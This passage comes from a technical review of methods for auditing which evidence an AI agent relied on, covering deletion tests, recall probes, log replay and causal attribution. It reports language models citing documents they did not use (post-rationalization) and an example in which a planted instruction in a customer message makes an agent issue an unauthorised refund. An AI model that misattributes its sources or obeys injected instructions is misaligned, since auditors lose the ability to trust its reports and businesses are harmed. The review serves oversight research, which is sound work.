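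The defender could measure more outputs, such as the reply to the customer, which may differ even between models with the same refund probabilities. If a reply included a detail found only in the email, that would be strong evidence that the model had used the email. But a reply without such details wouldn't show that the model had ignored the email, because a model can use a source without repeating anything distinctive from it.

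An auditor could use the four refund probabilities to certify that the agent would probably not have issued the refund without at least one of the two reports, but not to certify which report it used.

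## When the model already knew the answer

Premise 3 also has to hold for what the model learned in training, which no edit to the log can remove. A model can't have learned in training that a customer's parcel went missing last week, but it may have learned a retailer's public returns policy. Suppose a customer wants to return some boots 25 days after delivery. The agent retrieves the policy, which allows 30 days, issues a refund and cites the policy. If the model also learned the policy in training, deleting the document might lower the refund probability only from 0.95 to 0.93, whether the agent took the limit from the document or remembered it. The difference matters when the retailer shortens the limit to 14 days, because an agent that relies on memory may keep issuing refunds at 25 days and citing a policy that no longer allows them.

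### Citations added afterwards

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which writes an answer without citations and then produces a version with them. It could therefore answer from memory and find a matching document afterwards, which they call post-rationalization.

The study's highest rate of unfaithful citation, 57%, came from copying a phrase from the answer into a relevant document that the model had not cited. The rate was 12% when the phrase was copied into randomly chosen documents and 55% when it was copied into documents that the answer already cited for something else.

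Khan and Bhuyan show why the 55% figure needs a control. They chose documents that the answer already cited, so the citation rate without the planted phrase was 100%. With the phrase, their model cited the document in 79% to 90% of cases, counting any citation of it, but this high rate does not show that the phrase caused the citations. When they counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

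Even a well-controlled version of this test shows only that a citation can follow the wording of a document, not that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the copied words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it to follow that instruction.

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model it started from. One was 3 points worse on questions about web pages. The researchers switched off the agents' searching to give every model the same passages, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

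Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B by swapping internal values between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the process that produces citations can be separate from the one that produces the answer. But the study tested only one model in a simple setting, with one short document at a time, and did not trace how the model produced its answers.

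### Editing the document

An auditor can also change the policy's limit from 30 days to 14 and rerun the agent. If the agent now refuses the refund, it followed the document. If it still issues the refund, it probably relied on memory.

Abbas and colleagues ran this kind of test on six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, changing a date or number throughout the retrieved passages. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims carried a citation, although the passages no longer contained the original value.

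The test is easy to get wrong. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, and the rate for one model was 18.7% instead of 8.2%. For the same model, the rate also rose with the size of the edit, from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date shows good judgement, so Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence.

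The edit also creates a harder problem, a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that did not exist in the original decision. This model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. By the reasoning in Lewis's example of the major and the sergeant, the passage is the better candidate for the cause, because changing it changed the answer. But the model may rely on memory when it agrees with the passage and use the passage only when they conflict.

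### Names and evidence in 286 clinical decisions

In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) varied an agent's evidence and its access to memory separately. They built 286 questions, each pairing a disease with a gene that a drug might target. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, had to predict whether a drug programme that had completed mid-stage (Phase II) trials had advanced further. Each question came with a dossier of mostly genetic evidence. To block memory, they replaced the names of the gene, the disease and related items with meaningless codes and left every number unchanged.

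| What the agent received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 0.783 |
| Dossier with names hidden | 0.531 |
| Names without the dossier | 0.836 |

With the dossier alone, the agent did barely better than the 0.521 it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. It did best with no evidence. When Brilli and Georgila supplied false names, accuracy fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing, so the names must have been influencing the answers. The agent's average stated confidence was still 0.711. A rerun of 150 questions with complete logs found a similar pattern and no sign that the agent had looked anything up.

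The researchers then ran a recall probe. They removed the dossier and the prediction task, asked the model what the record showed for each pair, and let it answer "unknown". It gave a substantive answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. Its earlier predictions for the same pairs, made without the dossier, were right 84.9% of the time, and the two sets of answers agreed in 93.7% of cases.

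The model might have worked out some of these outcomes from its knowledge of biology, so the probe also included a question it couldn't answer that way: how many drug programmes a commercial database listed for each pair. The model's answers correlated with the true counts (rank correlation 0.654), so it had apparently memorized something about the records. But a planned test found no significant link between recognizing a pair and predicting its outcome correctly, so the probe can't show that memory produced any particular prediction.

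Replacing a gene's name with a code also prevents the agent from using general knowledge about the gene's function, so the 25-point drop in accuracy may overstate the role of memorized outcomes. Brilli and Georgila tried replacing the names with descriptions of what each gene does, but a model asked to identify the genes from these descriptions got 114 out of 120 exactly right, compared with 2 out of 72 from codes.

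### Why deleting the dossier settled nothing

Removing the dossier raised accuracy by 5 points and changed the number of correct answers by 15, so something about the dossier was affecting decisions. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the agent had ignored the evidence. The cause could have been the dossier's content, the extra length, the format, or the presence of a section labelled as evidence. Deletion alone changes all of these at once, so Brilli and Georgila conclude that it can't establish whether an agent used the content.

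A placebo test replaced each dossier with one from another question, and a separate test scrambled the dossier's numbers. Accuracy was lower in both tests than with no dossier, which suggests that any dossier might distract the agent. But the real dossiers were nearly useless too. A simple statistical model using 17 genetic features scored 0.495 on these questions, below the score for always giving the more common answer. Swapping one uninformative dossier for another would barely change accuracy, even if the agent had studied every number. A placebo is therefore most useful when the evidence it replaces is known to be informative.

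To check that the agent could respond to evidence at all, the researchers planted a line that pointed to one answer and was right 95% of the time. Accuracy rose to 0.962. When the line was unrelated to the truth, the agent followed it every time, and accuracy was 0.479. This positive control shows that the agent would act on a clear statement, but not that it could combine weak evidence spread over many numbers.

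An auditor should also count changed decisions rather than measure accuracy. If a dossier turned 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, it would have changed 40 decisions, but accuracy would stay the same.

### Removing a passage by degrees

Brilli and Georgila got clearer results from 96 questions in LitQA2, a test about findings in biology papers. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. They blanked out a growing share of the passage's words other than names, and ran every version both with the names shown and with them hidden.

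| Words removed | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| 33% | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.010 |
| 66% | 0.865 | 0.771 | 0.094 |
| 100% | 0.531 | 0.396 | 0.135 |

The names made no difference when the passage was intact, but they helped more as more of its words were removed. This trend was statistically significant (p = 0.004), though it comes from one fixed way of choosing which words to remove.

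The top row shows that the intact passage was enough without the names, but not that the agent relied on the passage when it also had the names. With the names and no passage, it answered 53.1% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers were presumably guesses, but for others the model's memory may also have been enough. Those questions have the same structure as the refund with two reports of a lost parcel, except that the auditor can't delete the model's memory.

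In other published tests, the effect of hiding names depended on what else the prompt contained. When the agent had to choose a gene from a list with little other information, accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.082, about chance level. Accuracy did not fall on 21 questions that supplied the DNA or protein sequences. All these results come from Claude Opus 5, and only some were repeated on a smaller model from the same family, so they don't show how common the problem is.

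### Knowledge the agent doesn't use

Comparing events from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, can help show whether the model used a name's meaning or a memorized outcome. Hiding a name removes its meaning in both periods, but the model can only have memorized outcomes from before the cutoff. Brilli and Georgila couldn't make this comparison because all their outcomes came from a single undated snapshot.

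*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) studied agents that traded shares around companies' earnings announcements. The largest gain came from a model that could see the company's name and had probably seen the outcome in training. Names also helped some agents choose which shares to buy after bad news, but they may have benefited from knowing what kind of company it was whose shares had fallen.

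A model can also remember something without using it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna remembered the periods in its test, but its forecasts were no better with company names than without them. So a recall probe can show that memory was available, but not that the agent relied on it.

An agent's own text can contain evidence that it relied on memory. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a trading agent justified an order by citing a price jump on 18 October, a date that appeared nowhere in its input. When the researchers masked the company names, such details disappeared from its explanations. A detail that no supplied source contains is good evidence of memory, unless the model made it up. The absence of such details proves little, as with details from the courier's email.

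### Removing, replacing and copying passages

Deletion tests work better when the evidence is informative and hard for the model to replace from memory. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) used questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model received five passages and reported which ones it had used. The researchers picked one of the reported passages, preferably one that the benchmark marked as supporting the answer, and removed it, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy.

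| Change to the passage | Qwen-3 8B, correct | GPT-5.2, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 48.0% |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 67.0% |

Removal and replacement had nearly the same effect, although replacement leaves no gap. Duplication lengthened the input but barely changed accuracy. The missing content therefore explains the drop in accuracy after removal better than the change in length does. Jain and Vedam still describe their results as sensitivity to a changed prompt and decline to call them causal in the strongest sense. They tested systems that retrieve once and then answer, which are much simpler than most agents.

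The no-retrieval control removed all the passages, and Qwen's accuracy on the 200 questions fell from 58% (116 correct answers) to 22% (44). So memory and guesswork together could have produced at most 38% of the original correct answers.

However, this control also changed the instructions. The usual prompt instructed the model to use only the supplied context, while the no-retrieval prompt instructed it to answer from its own knowledge. Under the usual prompt, a model that has memorized an answer may still write "Unknown" when the supporting passage is gone. Deletion would then produce a large drop even if the model had originally answered from memory and needed the passage only to have something to cite. An auditor should therefore run the no-evidence test twice, once with the agent's normal instructions and once with permission to use its own knowledge.

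### Controls for a deletion test

Even irrelevant material can raise scores. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of text generation from a curated collection, supplying the correct background material raised scores by 0.81 points over supplying none. Irrelevant material from the same collection raised them by 0.63, although some of it contained correct names by coincidence. With only the no-material comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole 0.81-point gain to the content of the correct material.

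A placebo can also make a model less accurate. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model worked solutions to unrelated problems, and the model scored 16.4 points lower than it did with no solutions. More than half of its wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. An auditor should choose a placebo that doesn't suggest a decision.

For the boots refund, a deletion test would need these controls:

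| Control | What the auditor does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Deletes the policy, with and without permission to use memory | Whether the agent would issue the refund anyway |
| Recall probe | Asks the model for the retailer's return limit in a new session | Whether the model knows the limit |
| Hidden name | Replaces the retailer's name with a code, with and without the policy | Whether the policy is enough when memory is harder to use |
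| Edited value | Changes 30 days to 14 in every copy of the policy | Whether the agent follows the document when it conflicts with memory |
| Placebo | Replaces the policy with a gift-card policy of similar length | Whether the presence of any policy is enough |
| Positive control | Adds a clear statement that this item can't be returned | Whether the agent responds to decisive evidence |
| Repeated run | Runs the unchanged log several times | How much the decision varies by chance |

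Suppose the model can't state the return limit when asked. Deleting the policy lowers the refund probability from 0.95 to 0.20, even when the model is allowed to use its memory, and replacing the policy with the gift-card policy has the same effect. Repeated runs of the unchanged log stay near 0.95. The auditor then has good reason to say that the refund depended on what the policy said.

If the model does know the limit and the probability stays at 0.93 without the policy, the auditor can say the agent would probably have issued the refund anyway. Even if the agent refuses the refund when the limit changes to 14 days, the auditor can't certify whether it originally took the 30-day limit from the document or from memory.

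## Decisions reached over many steps

An agent may take twenty steps to decide on a refund, with each step building on the ones before it. Premise 4 holds only if the replayed decision is the one the agent made. An investigator can replay a decision in two ways, which can produce very different results for the same source.

### Rescoring a log and rerunning an agent

Suppose the refund agent reads the order record at step 3, writes "parcel lost, refund due" in its notes at step 4, fills in a refund form at step 5 and issues the refund at step 6. An investigator can delete the record from the finished log and measure the probability of the refund at step 6. The note and the form remain in the log, so the probability may fall only from 0.95 to 0.90. The investigator could instead withhold the record at step 3 and let the agent continue from there. The agent would write a different note and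 probably never open the form, and the probability of a refund might fall to 0.05.

Rerunning the agent gives a drop of 0.90, which is the record's total effect on the outcome. Rescoring the log gives a drop of 0.05, which is the record's direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through later steps. The remaining 0.85 is the mediated effect, which reached the refund through the note and the form. A source can therefore get a low leave-one-out score on a finished log even if the agent relied on it heavily and no other source reports the same fact.

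Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, compared the two kinds of deletion. They use leave-one-out scores to decide which of an agent's tools to keep. In one of their tasks, one tool looks up a unit price of 63.52, another an exchange rate of 1.275, and a calculator works out that 12 units cost 971.86. The customer has already paid 960.00, so the model answers 11.86. If an investigator deletes only the price from the log, the calculator's 971.86 remains and the model can still do the subtraction. If the investigator reruns the tools without the price, the calculator returns an error.

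For this type of task, the price lookup scored 1.21 when the tools were rerun and 0.87 when only its own output was deleted. A sensor-reading tool's score fell from 1.86 to 0.55. Deletion alone gave lower scores because, as Zhang and colleagues write, "the recorded downstream output still carries the upstream information". The ranking of the tools hardly changed, so either method would do for choosing which tools to keep, but an auditor who reads the score as a measure of reliance would be misled. The rerun was also only partial, because the model's original answer stayed fixed, and it showed the model an error message, which can disturb the result like any other gap.

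Editing a log can also make it inconsistent with the state of the world. If an agent wrongly cancelled an order and an investigator edits the mistake out of its history, the order is still cancelled. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this mismatch would not normally arise, and that measuring the total effect requires going back to before the mistake.

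Rerunning has a different weakness because the agent makes every later decision again. If each of 20 later steps has a 98% chance of going the same way, only about two-thirds of reruns will follow the original path, even if the investigator changes nothing.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and sends the customer a confirmation. A developer who blamed the step that issued the refund would be wrong, because the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

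The tool treats the run as a causal model in which each action is a random draw from the language model's probabilities, given everything the agent has seen so far. An investigator can intervene at any step in five ways:

- redraw the action from the same model with the same history
- force a particular action
- replace what the agent observed, such as a tool's reply
- edit the history the agent sees
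- switch to a different model from that step on

The agent then completes the rest of the task many times, and a user-supplied scoring function rates each outcome. This produces a range of outcomes with a confidence interval.

Shah looks for the responsible step by redrawing each action in turn and measuring how much the average outcome changes. But redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so a harmless greeting at step 1 can appear to matter because the crucial decision at step 3 is redrawn too. Shah's remedy is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing any later step makes no detectable difference. The rule's drawback is that its result depends on the number of runs. More runs narrow the intervals, so the rule can end up selecting a late step with a tiny effect over an earlier step with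 a large one.

For failures that require two mistakes, Shah estimates a Shapley value for each step by holding some steps at their original actions, redrawing the others and averaging over random orders. In a test with three artificial steps, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those two steps had estimated values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third had a value of about 0. The estimates summed to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91.

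The true value, 0.91, equals $1 - q^2$, where *q* is the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong, so *q* is 0.3. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which counts some of the blame twice.

In another three-step test, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the middle step as the decisive one. These tests are sensible checks that the estimators work as Shah designed them to, but they don't show how well the method works on a deployed agent, where nobody knows the right answer in advance and a step is a page of text instead of a coin flip.

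### A four-step chain

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses a chain of four steps to show what happens when an investigator redraws actions. Each action is either 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, also a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

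The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call:

$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$$

In the run under investigation, the four actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. Suppose the investigator redraws step 0 and every step after it. The retrieval is now a new coin flip, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing from the retrieval onward gives the same average and effect. Step 0, which is useless, and the retrieval, which is decisive, therefore have the same score, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain.

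Mahale's alternative reuses the original run's random numbers in all later steps. The tool call copies the retrieval if its random number is below 0.9, and in the original run that number was 0.770. If the investigator redraws step 0, nothing else changes and the effect is exactly 0. If the investigator redraws the retrieval, the tool call copies the new value. The outcome is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the effect is still −0.50.

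To measure the retrieval's direct effect, the investigator redraws the retrieval while holding the tool call at its original value of 1. The outcome is then 0.5 or 1, averaging 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. Subtracting this from the total effect under shared randomness leaves an effect of −0.25 mediated by the tool call.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, shared randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
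|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2: no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Shah's rule and the largest effect under shared randomness often lead to different verdicts. Mahale applied both to 60 random runs of the chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, while the largest effect was at the retrieval in 52 runs. The outcome became fixed at the tool call, but the difference came from the retrieval, so Mahale doesn't treat the disagreement as an error in Shah's rule. An auditor would have to state whether a certificate refers to the step that fixed the outcome or the source of the difference.

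### What a zero can hide

Under shared randomness, a step with no influence always scores 0, but so can a step that had an influence. On about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value from the retrieval, 0 when the retrieval is 1 and 1 when it is 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so redrawing the retrieval has an effect of exactly 0. Fresh randomness also gives 0 on these runs. But the retrieval has a direct effect of size 0.25, because changing it while holding the tool call fixed changes the outcome.

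An exact zero like this requires two opposing influences of equal strength, which would be a coincidence in a real agent. Mahale tried six weightings and found exact zeros only when the weights were equal. But partial cancellation can also mislead an auditor. For example, with weights of 0.6 on the retrieval and 0.4 on the tool call, a run with a retrieval of 1 and a reversed tool call has a total effect of −0.10 and a direct effect of −0.30.

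Reporting the share of a step's influence that was mediated is also misleading when its direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. In another version of the chain, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated "share" is 133%. Mahale describes how effects could oppose each other in practice when a retrieved document supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag.

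A step can also score 0 because it never varies. If the tool call always copies the retrieval, redrawing it gives the same action every time, so it scores 0 however important it is. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original.

This seriously limits what redrawing can show about which evidence an agent used. If the refund agent always looks up the order before deciding, redrawing the lookup produces the same lookup, and the database returns the same record. The measured effect is 0 even if the refund depended entirely on the record. To test the record itself, the investigator has to replace the database's reply, which is another of Shah's interventions.

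Mahale rejects removing a step because, like deleting text, it puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation. Redrawing the step avoids this, but it tests only the agent's choices, so it can't test the order record, which came from the database. An investigator who wants to test the record must still choose what to replace it with, which raises all the problems of replacement text.

Mahale's direct effects have a similar weakness. They require the tool call to stay the same after the retrieval has changed, but the agent would make the same call only about one time in ten. In the refund example, this is like keeping the note "parcel lost" after giving the agent a record of a successful delivery. Mahale therefore advises reporting how plausible each fixed continuation is and treating the mediated effect as a rough bound when plausibility is low.

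### Sharing randomness between two texts

Reusing randomness is simple for a coin flip but hard for a language model. One common way to pick a token is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into stretches, each as long as one token's probability, and choose the token whose stretch contains a random number. An investigator can reuse that number after editing the input. But the edit slightly changes many of the probabilities, which shifts the boundaries between tokens, so the same number can land on a different token.

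Mahale calculated how often the two versions would pick the same token after an edit that moved about 18% of the probability. With 32 possible tokens, reusing the number gave the same token 41% of the time. The best possible method would reach 82%, but it requires the model's probabilities for both versions at every token. With 100,000 possible tokens, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary, agreement from reusing the number fell as low as 0.4% in some tests, while the best method stayed at 82%. These figures come from invented probabilities and depend heavily on how Mahale generated those probabilities.

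In another approach, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives every token its own random number, adds it to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the same random numbers are reused after an edit that raises the original token's odds relative to all the others, the model is certain to pick that token again. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same scheme to work backwards from a finished text to random numbers that could have produced it. This could help when the log doesn't include the original numbers, although many sets of numbers fit the same text.

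None of these methods keeps two runs matching for long once their texts differ. Even if each token had a 99% chance of matching, a passage of 100 tokens would match in full only 37% of the time. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools, points out that sharing random inputs doesn't guarantee similar results. An auditor should check how closely the runs match before relying on a method that assumes they do.

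### What a replay needs

On an ordinary server, a model can give different responses to the same request even when investigators try to avoid randomness by setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. Mahale cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The responses first differed at the 103rd token. This happened because the server processes requests in groups whose size depends on how busy it is, and the group size slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. With software designed to give the same results for any group size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

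Most customers of a commercial model can't choose that software. Shah found that a model running locally gave identical output on every run when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. A different graphics processor or software version can still change the output, so the log has to record both.

The investigator must also restore everything outside the model. Liu and Li (2026) note in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that text alone can't reconstruct hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have changed since the run. Rerunning a refund agent with its real tools could pay the customer twice. Shah's demonstrations therefore use mocked tools, which imitate the real ones without side effects, but a mocked database must return sensible results for queries the agent never made in the original run.

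People are even harder to simulate. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and replays the user's recorded messages, but a real user might have responded differently to the changed reply.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

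An auditor who only compared the copies with each other would have concluded that the replay was perfect. Checking only the final task scores would also have missed the problem, because they never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure should first report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. None of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's, reported this figure.

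*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, could be reproduced. Liu and Lu reran the agents' recorded code and compared the printed output, database changes and task test results with those of the original runs. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched on all three. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 runs matched.

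Most of that gap came from small differences in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. Without the text comparison, the figures were 66 and 70. A live agent would read that text and could respond to the differences, even if a person might dismiss them. In one case, two replays matched on every check, but the same password reset request then wrote different data to each database because their random number generators were in different positions, which none of the checks had covered.

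### Tests on running agents

Shah and Mahale tested their estimators on artificial structures with known answers. Mahale also designed an experiment on a live system but didn't have access to one, and so published the plan without results. Other researchers have since changed what running agents see or do, but mostly to answer different questions.

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of coding agents' histories while they worked, across 9,400 runs. When the researchers left the two most recent steps intact, 37 of 42 tests showed no significant drop in the number of tasks solved. The agents often refetched deleted tool outputs, at up to 7.5 times the usual rate. A rerun can therefore show no effect because the agent has recovered the deleted information. To prevent this with the refund agent, the investigator has to block its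 access to the order record in the database as well as delete the record from its history.

Deleting content before the agent had seen it did much more harm, with a significant drop in 19 of 42 tests. One likely reason is that two steps are often enough for an agent to act on a tool's output or write down what it needs. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), randomly deleting 10% at a time reduced the total text the model read by 61%, but deleting 20% reduced it by only 44%. The paper attributes this to the different paths the agents took after each deletion.

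Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, come closest to Shah's method with real language models. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated back office. The researchers take a failed run, restore the exact state before a chosen step and check that every earlier observation is the same. They then replace one action, let the same agent continue five times and subtract the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes ahead at the same step:

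$$\text{repair} = \text{success rate with new action} - \text{success rate with original action}$$

The agents tended to repeat the 62 failures, but when the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step as a placebo, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, an investigator who changed a step would have credited these recoveries to the change.

A repair can succeed without identifying the cause. In one 44-step run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about late-delivery compensation. Rewriting the email at step 43 succeeded in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Looking up a particular order at step 34 succeeded in three out of five, compared with none for the placebo. Canale and Soulis accept that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may not be the earliest cause. *CausalFlow*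 (2026) also searches for single-step changes that turn failure into success, so the same caution applies.

In the most direct test of evidence, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable to running agents in 43 of their tasks. The probability that the agents acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, depending on the agent, but they still acted in 47% to 54% of the runs without the record. In up to 22 of the tasks, Lin and colleagues also altered the record so that it ruled the action out, which lowered the probability of acting by 55 to 70 points.

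These averages over many runs also limit what can be true of a single run. Suppose an agent acts in 90 of 100 runs with the record and 50 of 100 without it, roughly as in this experiment. At most 50 of the 90 actions would have happened anyway, so at least 40 depended on the record. Since the agent does not act in 50 of 100 runs without the record, at most 50 of the 90 can have depended on it. The record therefore made the difference in 44% to 56% of those 90 runs, but the averages can't show whether a particular run was one of them.

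A larger effect gives a more useful answer. If the refund agent issues a refund in 95% of reruns with the order record and 5% without it, at most 5 of every 95 refunds issued with the record would have happened without it. The chance that this refund depended on the record is therefore at least 90/95, or about 95%. The auditor can calculate this without recording or sharing any randomness, and needs only that the reruns behave like the original agent, which the auditor can check by replaying the unedited run first.

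## How well deletion scores recover the annotated sources of agent actions

Scoring a finished log takes much less work than rerunning the agent, so auditors would often prefer scoring if it identified the right sources. Several groups have tested whether it does by marking the source of each action in a log, by hand or with a language model, and counting how often a score ranks the marked source first.

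### Revealing a log one item at a time

Qian and colleagues start by finding the item in the log that did most to make the action likely. They show the model the log up to item $C_i$, measure the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took, and calculate how much each new item raised it:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

They call $g_i$ the temporal gain. In their example, an agent refunds a customer who only asked about a delivery. If the probability of a refund is 0.02 after the customer's question and 0.60 once the log includes the memory of past refunds that earned high scores, the gain from the memory is log(0.60/0.02), about 3.4, so an investigator would look for the evidence in that memory.

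The result depends on the order of entries in the log. If the order record and the courier's email both report a lost parcel and either is enough for a refund, whichever comes first gets a gain of 2.94 and the other gets 0. If the refund requires both reports, the later one gets all the credit.

They then calculate the drop and hold scores for each sentence *s* in the chosen item. With *C* as the log up to and including that item, these are

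$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

When they add the two, the probability given the intact log cancels out:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

The total therefore compares two altered inputs, one of which is a single sentence with no surrounding log, so it depends heavily on how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. Unlike leave-one-out, it can distinguish the two reports of the lost parcel from an irrelevant sentence when either report is enough for a refund. Each report's total is log(0.95/0.95) = 0, while the irrelevant sentence gets log(0.05/0.95), about −2.94. Leave-one-out gives all three a score of 0. But each report also gets a total of 0 when the refund requires both, so the total can't distinguish an agent that needs both reports from one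 that needs only one.

The refund case is only an illustration, and the test used eight other trajectories from Llama 3.1 70B. In one, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair after the user reports that an expensive laptop helped them earn $800. The user's report had the highest gain, and the sentence about the $800 ranked first within it.

Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five chose. Drop plus hold ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and *ContextCite*. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 correct out of 16, so the difference may come from two cases. Qian and colleagues give no accuracy figure for temporal gain, which chooses the item to search.

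### Sources near the action and further back

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* provides a much larger test, with 1,351 trajectories. Each has one "primary" source, the item annotated as the root cause of the action. Leave-one-out ranked the primary source first in 53.7% of cases, and an incremental method based on temporal gain did so in 36.9%.

The averages conceal large differences between types of action. "Ordinary" actions in the table advance the user's task.

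| Action | Position of the source | Cases | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Immediately before | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Further back | 292 | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe | Immediately before | 189 | 85.2% | 41.3% |
| Unsafe | Further back | 342 | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | Immediately before | 205 | 94.6% | 18.0% |
| Refusal | Further back | 204 | 44.6% | 12.7% |

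The perfect scores in the top row mean little, because typically only the agent's instructions and the user's request came before the action.

Leave-one-out leads overall because it is better at finding nearby sources. Across the three types of action combined, it found about 92% of the sources that came immediately before the action, while the incremental method found 45%. For sources further back, leave-one-out found about 30% and the incremental method 32%. A rule that always picked the previous item would have been right in 511 of the 1,349 scored cases (37.9%), slightly better than the incremental method did overall.

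Sources further back are harder to find partly because there are more candidates. But we would also expect accuracy to fall with distance in a test that measures only direct effects, because the agent has had more chances to copy a distant source's content into later steps. This may explain the 12.0% for ordinary actions, where the source is often the user's original request and later steps show what the request was. Random guessing would probably have done slightly better. The score still carried some information. The average of one divided by the source's rank was 0.512, so the source often ranked second or third.

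For some unsafe actions, the benchmark also marks chains of further items. An attack chain traces how an attacker's influence spread through the log, and an execution chain lists the steps that carried out the unsafe action. Leave-one-out placed about 77% of an average execution chain among its top three items but only 23% of an average attack chain. The incremental method found 42% of the execution chain and 37% of the attack chain. Both methods therefore recovered less of the attack chain, which an auditor investigating a hijacked agent needs more, because the auditor can already see in the log which steps carried out the action but still has to work out how the attacker got in.

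The benchmark's description doesn't name the model that calculated these probabilities. If it wasn't the model that ran the agent, the scores measure how a different model responds to the log.

### Answering a particular question

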